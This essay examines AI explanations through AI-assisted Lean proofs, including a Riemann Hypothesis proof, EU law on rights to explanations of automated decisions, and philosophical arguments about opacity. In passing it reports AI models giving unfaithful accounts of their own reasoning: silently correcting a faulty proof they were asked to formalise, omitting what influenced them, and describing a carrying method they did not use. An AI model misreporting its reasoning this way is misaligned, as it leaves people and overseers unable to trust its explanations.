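They show this with a theorem that a school pupil could check:

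*x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), which can't be negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup> instead, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At *x* = 0, the faulty product is −1 and the correct one is 1. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted this proof, but the written one was still wrong.

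In OpenAI's work, they found mismatches of a subtler kind. One lemma in the manuscript concerns a function *F* and the solution *N*<sup>−1</sup>*F* of an equation that involves it. The lemma limits how large the solution and its derivatives can be, given the size of *F* and its derivatives:

- Manuscript: ‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *C*<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+4</sub>
- Lean: ‖*N*<sup>−1</sup>*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *K*<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+5</sub>

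The subscript on each pair of bars is the number of derivatives that count towards the size, and *C*<sub>*m*</sub> and *K*<sub>*m*</sub> are constants. The manuscript's claim is stronger because it needs control of only four extra derivatives of *F*, while the Lean code needs five. They differ because the two arguments add up different infinite series. Lean has therefore not confirmed the manuscript's version of the lemma, but the mismatch alone doesn't indicate an error in the manuscript, since both series have finite sums. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a substantially different argument.

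Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the manuscript is wrong, but they argue that it still needs ordinary peer review. They add a theoretical result that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This probably matters less in practice than it sounds, because a result about all possible texts doesn't show that one particular paper is hard to compare with its code. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

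People can hardly read the argument that Lean has verified, so anyone who wants to understand the theorem has to rely largely on a prose argument that nobody has fully verified. Kim and Lee's translator had a similar weakness, since it had to reach the solver's answer but could use any argument to get there.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann Hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose inputs one can picture as points on a plane. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros lie on a single vertical line. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given limit can differ from a formula's estimate. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and built much work on the assumption that it was true.

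On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it and a generalisation to a family of related functions. He posted a four-page note and a proof in Lean. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo keeps a record of the checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the size of the proof as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines.

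Alpöge openly admitted that he had mastered little of this. Binayak Dasgupta reports in the Hindustan Times that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, after which, he said, Claude "far outpaced me". Claude suggested, for example, how long to make a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge warned in a footnote that his own summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". Several news reports say that an attempt to put the proof into ordinary language ran to 250,000 pages, but International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that he later apologised for a joke about that figure, so the figure may not be reliable.

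The checks took about a day. On 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and the one behind Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, issued a joint statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, which rules out the twin-prime kind of mistake. The groups used several proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checkers on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

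Rubinstein ran his own check the same day. All the files compiled, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written kernel checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Few theorems of any length have been checked so thoroughly, and this check was done before anyone could explain why the theorem was true.

### Whether the length was essential

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. The compact edition passed Rubinstein's checks the next day, after six kernels had accepted it.

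The compact version is more than two hundred times shorter than the original. Somebody who read one line a minute for eight hours every day would need 97 years for the original and just over five months for the compact version. So at least 99.5% of the original lines were unnecessary, and Alpöge had admitted on 24 November that the code was "full of garbage". For five days the proof looked like a good candidate for what Humphreys calls essential opacity, but it was unreadable mainly because of how Alpöge and Claude had first written it down.

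This evidence has limits. Logicians have known since Gödel that some short statements have only enormously long proofs. The Riemann Hypothesis isn't an extreme case, but other theorems that machines prove may be. Counting lines is also a crude way to measure an argument, so it gives only a vague idea of how long a written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be. The two editions of Sernau's rewrite differ in length by a factor of four. A reader of the Computational Complexity post reports that for some results in computer science, a formal proof is around 1,000 times as long as the same proof written by a person, a ratio mathematicians call the *de Bruijn factor*.

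A shorter proof may be no easier to understand. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide shows that the Riemann Hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It doesn't prove the main inequality, but reduces it to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It also relies on the Lean code for part of the argument.

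MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes a much shorter account that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published on 2 December. Her six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT, starts from a similar sum but samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She proves that if a weighted total of these samples stays below a certain bound, the Riemann Hypothesis must be true. A single zero off the line would make the sum swing widely enough to push the total past the bound, and the fourth powers are close enough together for the samples to detect the swing. A mathematician can follow the argument in one sitting. But Holtz doesn't prove that the total stays below the bound, and readers still need the Lean proof for that.

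Both accounts therefore explain why the inequality would settle the Riemann Hypothesis, but not why the inequality holds, which is the harder part. Even so, they appeared within two weeks of a proof that its own author couldn't explain, which is quick progress for a problem that had been open for 167 years.

### A long manuscript written without AI

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* gives its history. Masullo had worked on the problem without AI for almost twelve years and aimed to prove the hypothesis for a wider family of functions than Alpöge's. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, had been reading the manuscript for months, and the two had planned to work on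 it for another year. Conrad said they released it early because staying silent would have strengthened the belief that human creativity needs AI.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, found with the help of AI models. He declined to say whether even the strategy was sound. The draft was also plainly unfinished, as Masullo had left himself a note on page 522 to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Experts were fairly sceptical that the proof was correct, according to ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu“*.

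The two proofs are almost opposite in what they give a reader. Masullo's introduction sketches how he means to get from a formula about the zeros to a conclusion about where they can be, so a specialist can see what he is trying to do, but nobody knows whether it works. With Alpöge's proof, people knew that it worked within a day and are still trying to find out what it does. The comparison also shows how slow and fallible human checking is for an argument of this size. As *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026) relates, Conrad had studied the draft closely and had so far thought well of it. (That is no criticism of Conrad, since helping a colleague to improve a draft is different from hunting for a fatal error in it.)

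One unfinished manuscript is too little evidence to judge what people can do without AI, but it shows that people can't always follow or check a proof that another person wrote.

### Announcing a proof before understanding it

Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have published when he did. Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University criticized the proof itself, telling *Quanta Magazine* that mathematics, like the rest of science, is about the question "why?", and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

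Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge, although he tells his students that the goal is understanding. In a blog post of 23 November, quoted by the Hindustan Times, he wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and he concluded, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared Alpöge to someone in a library of every possible book who finds the volume containing the proof and takes it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

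Maynard's view lies between these. He was 98% or 99% sure that the proof was correct, and thought it might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it. But almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so learning that it was true mattered less to him than learning why. Alpöge has promised to write the argument out properly. He thinks that the Riemann Hypothesis "should be easy" and that most of his argument will turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

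Part of this dispute is about what publishing a proof commits its author to. Gamburd observes that publication used to announce a result, identify who deserved the credit, and show that somebody understood it, all at once. Lean allows people to announce a result without showing that anybody understands it. Later events partly support Calegari, because Rubinstein and Holtz could start explaining the proof only once they had it. They also support Conrad, because Sernau and his colleagues, who work at the same company as Alpöge, needed only five days to make the proof two hundred times shorter. Alpöge could have waited a week and released something much better.

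Waiting may become less common as results multiply. The newsletter Understanding AI counted 706 significant mathematical results that OpenAI released at once in October. Explaining the Riemann proof has already occupied several specialists for weeks, and most of those results will attract far less attention. Gamburd expects proofs to become less readable, because developers reward models for proofs that a proof checker accepts, not for proofs that people can read. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions to grade-school mathematics problems also became less readable when they rewarded only correct answers. Sernau's rewrite suggests that AI can also help make proofs more readable, at least when someone asks it to.

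### How human the mathematics is

These results draw on human mathematics, so they don't show that the machines have invented an alien kind. Claude's chain of transformations consists of *theta lifts*, which number theorists already used. According to MeteoWeb, the proof also adapts ideas developed around the Weil conjectures, a famous set of problems that mathematicians solved in the last century. Rubinstein's guide lists the published results on which the Lean code depends. Like the Navier–Stokes agents, which followed a line of work that people had begun, Claude started with human concepts and an approach that people had chosen.

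The machine's advantage may come largely from how widely it can search. Gamburd cites an August survey by Timothy Gowers, who found that AI's successes in mathematics up to then were mostly counterexamples. Machines had found them by drawing on wide knowledge and trying many approaches that people would have thought unlikely to work. This is the parallel search that Griffiths had in mind with the Rubik's cube. The Navier–Stokes result fits this description fairly well, since it gives an example of a flow that breaks down. The Riemann proof fits it less well, because it establishes something about every zero, which no single example could do.

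Gowers proposed looking further, for proofs by methods that are new and surprising but seem natural with hindsight. People can't yet say whether the Riemann proof qualifies because they don't yet understand it. Peter Sarnak of Princeton suggested a harder test, named after AlphaZero, in which a machine gets a famous conjecture but no human mathematics and must determine whether the conjecture is true. Sarnak expects machines to fail because people needed whole theories to prove such conjectures. Nobody has reported a machine passing, so mathematics has no equivalent of what AlphaZero learned about chess without human games.

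### Where there is no proof checker

The Hindustan Times points out that companies are using the same models in medicine and materials science, where no software can verify an answer that nobody can explain.

In mathematics, experts can agree on exactly what a theorem says, and the hypothesis was in Mathlib before the proof existed. In medicine, the best treatment could mean the one that gives the longest life, the least pain or the lowest risk of disaster. A system could do very well by one of these measures while the doctor has another in mind. It would then have solved the wrong problem, like the mathematician who left out "larger than *n*", but no expert could find the mistake by reading one line.

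The evidence is also weaker in fields such as medicine and materials science. A Go program can play thousands of games in a day, each with a clear winner. A clinical trial can show that patients do better on average when doctors follow a system's advice, but it takes years and doesn't show whether the advice was right for a particular patient. A new alloy is easier to test, since someone can make it and try to break it, but each attempt takes time and money.

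Simplifying a system's reasoning is also riskier. Sernau could throw away nearly all of Alpöge's code because Lean would have rejected the result if he had removed anything essential. Someone who reduces a diagnostic system to a few rules for doctors has no such protection. She can compare the rules with the system on past patients, but the rules and the system may still differ on the next patient. Schwartz's particle physicists found that their network always outperformed the simple measurements they drew from it.

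A mathematician who couldn't follow a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would lack the understanding she most wanted, but she could still rely on the theorem. A doctor who follows the reasoning behind a recommendation may notice that it depends on a mislabelled scan or a drug the patient no longer takes. If she can't follow it, she loses one of her few ways to catch a mistaken recommendation before treating the patient.

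## Which standards should apply to AI explanations

How much explanation people should ask of a machine depends partly on what other ways they have to check its output. A mathematician can use a proof assistant, and a doctor can sometimes order another test, but a rejected loan applicant usually has very few ways to check the decision. European law gives the applicant some rights to an explanation, but philosophers disagree about whether a machine's decision should require more explanation than the same decision made by a person.

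### What European law requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. Dun & Bradstreet, a company that rates people's creditworthiness, had automatically rated hers too low. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. But the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

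The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company can't satisfy it by sending her a complex formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It must make clear which of her personal data it used, however complicated the calculation was. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

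The right is therefore to an explanation of how the decision was made, in terms a lay person can follow. A good justification for refusing CK wouldn't satisfy this right if it had played no part in the refusal. The Court requires an explanation of the process because the GDPR also lets people contest automated decisions, and they can't do so effectively without understanding what led to them.

CK also needed a way to check whether the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. With these, someone could have recalculated her score and compared it with the others. The CJEU didn't adopt these disclosures as a minimum. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to show the material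 to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. CK might therefore have to rely on an official to check the explanation for her.

This right covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, worried that a company could avoid it by giving a human a minor role in the decision. The CJEU made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (EU Law Radar, *Case C-245/25, DZI*).

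The EU's *AI Act* goes further, because it also covers decisions that people make with a machine's help. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Explaining the system's role means describing the process, but the "main elements" could be the organisation's reasons. The wording doesn't clearly require an account of how the system arrived at its output. A bank might comply by saying that its software rated the applicant a high risk, that an employee reviewed the rating, and that her existing debts were the deciding factor.

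It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for uses such as employment, education and access to essential services now apply from 2 December 2027. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't postpone Article 86, so that article seems to have applied since August. However, the text does postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A person may therefore have a legal right to an explanation but be unable to use it until December 2027.

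Two Bulgarian cases have already raised Article 86 before the CJEU. In one, described in Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the Article applied to the company's automatic calculation of fees. The other is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert used software to prepare his report. The Bulgarian court asked whether he must give a full account of the algorithm or whether checking the result against his own knowledge is enough. EU Law Radar points out that requiring a full account would make most commercial software unusable in court, but that otherwise the software's licence would determine how much anyone could explain. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thinks neither case can succeed under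 Article 86 yet, so the Court may not settle this soon.

### Whether people are as opaque as machines

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that some proposals for regulating AI ask for more than is necessary or helpful. Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks their argument down as follows:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
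2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues want machines to give the kind of explanation people give each other, and no more. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means explaining what someone does by their beliefs and goals. For example, a hiring committee might tell a candidate that it found her references unconvincing, but nobody expects it to describe what happened in its members' brains.

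The first premise relies on evidence that people often misreport the reasons for their decisions, as the shoppers who praised identical stockings seem to have done. Bonezzi and colleagues found that people overrate how well they understand human decision-makers, which may be why they don't notice this misreporting.

One reply is that the reasons people give also affect what they do next. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has committed herself to a standard. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will probably complain, so she has a motive to make her stated reason true from then on. Later choice-blindness experiments support this. When researchers showed people the same pairs of faces again, those who had defended a choice they hadn't made tended to pick the face they had defended. In another study, people misled about their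 own view of a policy often still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

Software that explains a separate "black box" system does not change how that system works. It changes the inputs, measures how the outputs change and infers a plausible explanation. Suppose a system that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the explanation software reports that it relied on age, because the two are correlated in the records. Repeating this explanation will not make the system rely on age instead, so the explanation will stay false until somebody corrects the software.

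This difference is real, but it may not make people much more transparent in the cases that matter most. A recruiter's colleagues can complain only about inconsistencies they notice. If a doctor judges the same symptoms to be milder when a patient has a foreign accent, she can sincerely say that she sends home everyone with mild symptoms, and her record will look consistent. The argument also applies better to separate explanation software than to reasoning models, which use what they have already written as they continue reasoning. In the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, training a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it also improved its behaviour when nobody interrupted it.

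Another reply is that human intuition can come from training that other people have examined and criticised. An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis but unable to say why, because she has forgotten the rules she learned as a student. A machine-learning system, by contrast, finds its patterns largely on its own. But people also absorb prejudices this way, so good training doesn't guarantee that a hunch is reliable.

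The example of the reoffending system is also a problem for the standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose. Zerilli has since suggested that a machine's explanations should let people predict its decisions at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions. "It relied on age" could pass that test even if the system used ethnicity, as long as the two are correlated strongly enough in the data. A defendant who wants to know whether the system used his ethnicity would then get the wrong answer. Vaassen also notes that many philosophers deny that current AI systems have beliefs and goals. If they are right, explanations in those terms may be convenient fictions.

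### Whether equal opacity would justify equal standards

Hill attacks the other premise. He argues that even if people and machines are equally opaque, hidden human thinking is less dangerous. Human thought developed slowly, in similar environments, and works in much the same way in everyone, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. He borrows an extreme example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI finds a strange way to carry out its instructions and turns the universe into paper clips. No human official would decide to do that, even if we knew very little about how her brain works.

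His more ordinary example is discrimination. People will continue to be racist in predictable ways, but machines may find new ways to be racist and to hide it. Pointing out that people are also biased doesn't answer this worry.

The hidden reasoning of humans is perhaps less safe and uniform than Hill suggests. A bank's 200 loan officers may each have different prejudices and moods, while one unchanging computer model would treat identical applications identically. The model may be stranger than any of the officers but easier to test. If people are worried about behaviour that nobody expects, an explanation may do little to protect them. Hill himself says that an AI's plausible reasons could hide what should alarm people. His argument is therefore a better case for investigating machines more thoroughly than for asking them for fuller explanations.

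Philosophers who defend a double standard also point to malfunctions. They suspect that when a technical detail makes a machine go wrong, nobody can understand what happened without knowing how the machine works. For example, an automated bus might brake hard on an empty road. "It believed there was a pedestrian ahead and wanted to avoid her" may be a good explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, but to keep the bus from doing it again, an engineer needs to know that a dirty lens made a shadow look solid.

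People arguably apply the same standard to one another here. If a human driver brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, her family will send her to a doctor, who will examine her eyes and brain. In general, reasons seem to be enough while a decision-maker is working properly, but not when it breaks down. People would then examine machines more often, because machines break down in more unfamiliar ways, but this would not be a double standard in principle.

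Privacy is also a reason for a double standard, regardless of which decision-maker is more opaque. People have a right to privacy, so a court may not scan a judge's brain or read her diary to find out why she passed a sentence. Machines have no such right, although the companies that own them have trade secrets. If inspecting a machine takes little effort and harms nobody, a judge's right to privacy is a poor reason not to do it.

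### Reasons to want an explanation from an accurate machine

Unlike the arguments above, Vaassen's argument for transparency doesn't depend on comparing machines with people. He imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job. It is fair and the most reliable way of choosing them, and rejected applicants can ask for a human review, but nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants to work for the government can't tell whether to study for better grades, take part in an exchange programme or stay in the student union. Vaassen argues that this undermines her autonomy, because she can't plan her life around the decision.

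On his account, a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor, while leaving the other causes alone, would change the outcome or its probability. An explanation doesn't need to describe the internal mechanism. He gives the example of telling an applicant that her form activated node 64879508, which might be true but would be useless to her. She needs the pattern connecting inputs to outputs, which researchers can often find by varying the inputs and recording the results.

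The CJEU similarly suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. But many such statements may be true at once. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points, and an applicant has 56. Earning €2,000 more a year would have given her 4 more points, and living in the next postcode would have given her 5. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with a higher income, and never mention the postcode. This doesn't help her if she can't earn more, and it misleads her if she suspects discrimination. Vaassen recommends offering a range of realistic ways to change the outcome rather than the smallest change as measured by the system.

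Supporting autonomy can make a system less accurate, however, because people may change what it measures without changing what it is supposed to predict. GOV-1 might favour students who went on an exchange because such students tended to be curious. Once every applicant knows this, incurious students will go on exchanges too, and the system will get worse at selecting. So the argument works best for criteria that people can meet only by becoming better candidates or safer borrowers. It applies just as much to human selection committees, as Vaassen accepts, and it hardly applies to a patient, who wants the right diagnosis rather than a way to influence it.

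Other philosophers argue that anyone who decides something important about a person owes her *due consideration*, which means finding out what bears on her case and giving it proper weight. A loan officer who relays a score without knowing what it depends on can't tell whether something unusual about the applicant makes it misleading. But a rule can be transparent and still give nobody individual consideration, such as one that refuses everyone who earns less than €20,000. And if an opaque system judges applicants more accurately than the officer does, she might treat them worse by overruling it. Due consideration seems to require that applicants can add facts to their case and that somebody takes those facts seriously, which is possible even if the system remains partly opaque.

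In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) considers how people regard the institutions that use AI. He calls power legitimate when those subject to it widely believe it is exercised rightfully. He argues that accurate decisions don't guarantee this, because people also want to know who made the rules, to hear reasons they can follow and to have a way to object. Where explaining every decision isn't feasible, he suggests publishing stable principles for what a system will and won't do, sending letters that plainly explain decisions with serious consequences, and offering a second review.

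Because this standard depends on what people believe, a fluent but false explanation might lead them to accept a decision as readily as a true one would. Language models are good at writing fluent explanations, and reasoning models often don't mention what influenced them, so people's acceptance of a decision is a poor sign that the explanation is accurate.

Even a true explanation of one decision can leave out important facts about the system that made it. Hannah Louise Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, gives the example of a benefits claimant who learns why an algorithm turned her down. The explanation may not reveal that the data are biased or that a private supplier influenced the design. Discovering this usually requires comparing many decisions, which an auditor can do much more easily than a claimant.

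### Accuracy without an explanation

In 2019, Alex John London gave the best-known argument against making explanation a general requirement. As Vaassen summarises it, many common medical treatments work in ways that patients, doctors and even researchers don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to do so because it worked. By this reasoning, a hospital with good evidence that a diagnostic system is accurate should use it, even if nobody can explain its diagnoses. Insisting on an explanation could mean choosing a less accurate system and harming patients.

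London's argument is strong, but it relies on evidence of a system's accuracy being as good as the evidence for a drug. A drug is the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a diagnostic system may be used with different scanners, patients and record-keeping habits. Suppose the hospital that supplied the training data used its newest scanner mostly for its sickest patients. The system might learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. It would then do well in tests at that hospital and badly elsewhere. Someone who knew how the system worked might spot the problem before it harmed anybody.

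An overall accuracy figure can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If a system makes no mistakes on 300 patients, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of making none. If 30 of those patients were over 80, the true error rate for that age group could be nearly 10% by the same calculation. These problems with the evidence make London's condition harder to meet, but they don't refute him, because better trials would reduce them.

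### Five standards and three cases

Much of this dispute is about different things that people could ask for when they want to rely on a machine's answer:

1. *Proven reliability*: the system has a record of being right in similar cases.
2. *Independent verification*: someone else, or separate software, has established that this particular answer is right.
3. *A faithful account*: the explanation reports what in fact produced the answer.
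4. *Contestable reasons*: the person affected gets reasons specific enough to dispute, and somebody with the power to change the decision considers her objections.
5. *A human-like process*: the system takes the steps that a person would take.

A system can meet any one of these standards and fail the others. Alpöge's original proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed independent verification, although nobody could follow it. When Claude added 36 and 59, it said that it had carried the one. Anyone can check that method, but it isn't how Claude actually got the answer. A person who reasons in a human way may be unreliable and unable to say how she reached her conclusion.

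London defends reliability, while Vaassen and the CJEU want a faithful account in a form people can use. Abiri is mainly concerned with reasons that people can contest. Zerilli and colleagues ask for reasons in a human form but don't ask for a human-like process, and they reject inspecting the system's internal workings. Hardly anyone in this debate argues that machines should have to think as people do.

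| Standard | A refused loan | A medical diagnosis | A theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven reliability | Important, but hard to prove for refusals | Essential | Not needed once a proof checker has accepted the proof |
| Independent verification | Possible for the applicant's data, but not for the prediction | Valuable where a further test exists | Essential, including a check of the statement |
| Faithful account | Essential | Useful for finding faults, and essential if bias is suspected | Not needed to establish the theorem |
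| Contestable reasons | Essential | Needed when doctor and patient choose what to do | Needed only if someone doubts the statement or the checker |
| Human-like process | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The loan needs the most explanation, partly because the bank has little other evidence to offer. Even if the bank somehow knew that 90% of 10,000 refusals were right, 1,000 people would have missed out on a loan they could have repaid, and none of them could tell from that figure that they had been wrongly refused.

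Reasons that people can contest might be a suitable standard for AI explanations. A loan applicant who learns that the bank counted a debt she has already paid off can show it the receipt. But the reasons also have to be faithful to how the decision was made. Otherwise, she could prove she paid the debt and still not get the loan, because something else had decided the matter. European law broadly supports both requirements. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the AI Act should eventually strengthen her rights under the GDPR.

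In the diagnosis, the doctor and patient both want the right answer, so a reliable system is worth more to them than an eloquent one. The doctor still needs some reasons, because she may have information that the system lacks, such as that the shadow on the scan is an old scar. A report of a "suspicious area in the upper left lung" would let her check this without a description of the system's whole computation. A faithful account becomes more important if somebody suspects that the system treats some patients worse than others, although comparing its results for similar patients may show this more reliably.

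According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, AI in medical devices belongs to a separate group of high-risk products, whose rules apply from 2 August 2028. Article 86 doesn't cover that group. The GDPR right may not help either if a doctor makes the final decision, unless she relies so heavily on the system that its output in effect determines the decision. These two laws may therefore entitle someone to a fuller explanation of a refused €10 phone contract than of an AI system's cancer diagnosis. London could defend this difference, since regulators can demand evidence that a medical device works. But patients may also have rights to information under national medical law, whether or not the doctor used AI.

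Confidence in the theorem rests almost entirely on verification. Alpöge's proof needed no record of reliability, because the checkers would have rejected it if it had been wrong. But mathematicians still don't understand why the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and a faithful account of how Claude found the proof wouldn't necessarily tell them. It could run to thousands of pages of failed attempts, and they would probably learn more from a short argument that Claude never considered. They want reasons they can follow, even if those aren't the reasons that led the machine to the answer.

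### When a human-like process does matter

In all three cases, a human-like process would be valuable mainly as a means to something else. It might make a faithful account easier to follow, since a person would recognise each step. It might also make a system's mistakes easier to predict, which is part of what Hill finds reassuring about people. But it could bring human faults with it, and nobody should want a loan system that reasons exactly like a prejudiced loan officer.

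A human-like process can even be a disadvantage when people and machines check each other's work. Suppose a radiologist and a system each miss 10% of tumours. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of tumours will be missed by both. If the system reads scans just as she does and misses the same tumours, that figure will be 10%, and adding the system won't catch any tumours she would have missed.

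The process itself matters for a few tasks. A psychologist who uses a language model as a theory of how people read needs it to slow down where readers do, and for the same reasons. Oh and Linzen want to give models worse memories for this purpose. The process also matters in teaching. If a pupil adds 36 and 59 and gets 85, a good tutor will see that she forgot to carry the one. A tutoring program could get 95 by Claude's combination of a rough estimate and an exact last digit, and still fail to identify the pupil's mistake. It also has to be able to work through the sum as she did, including the mistake.
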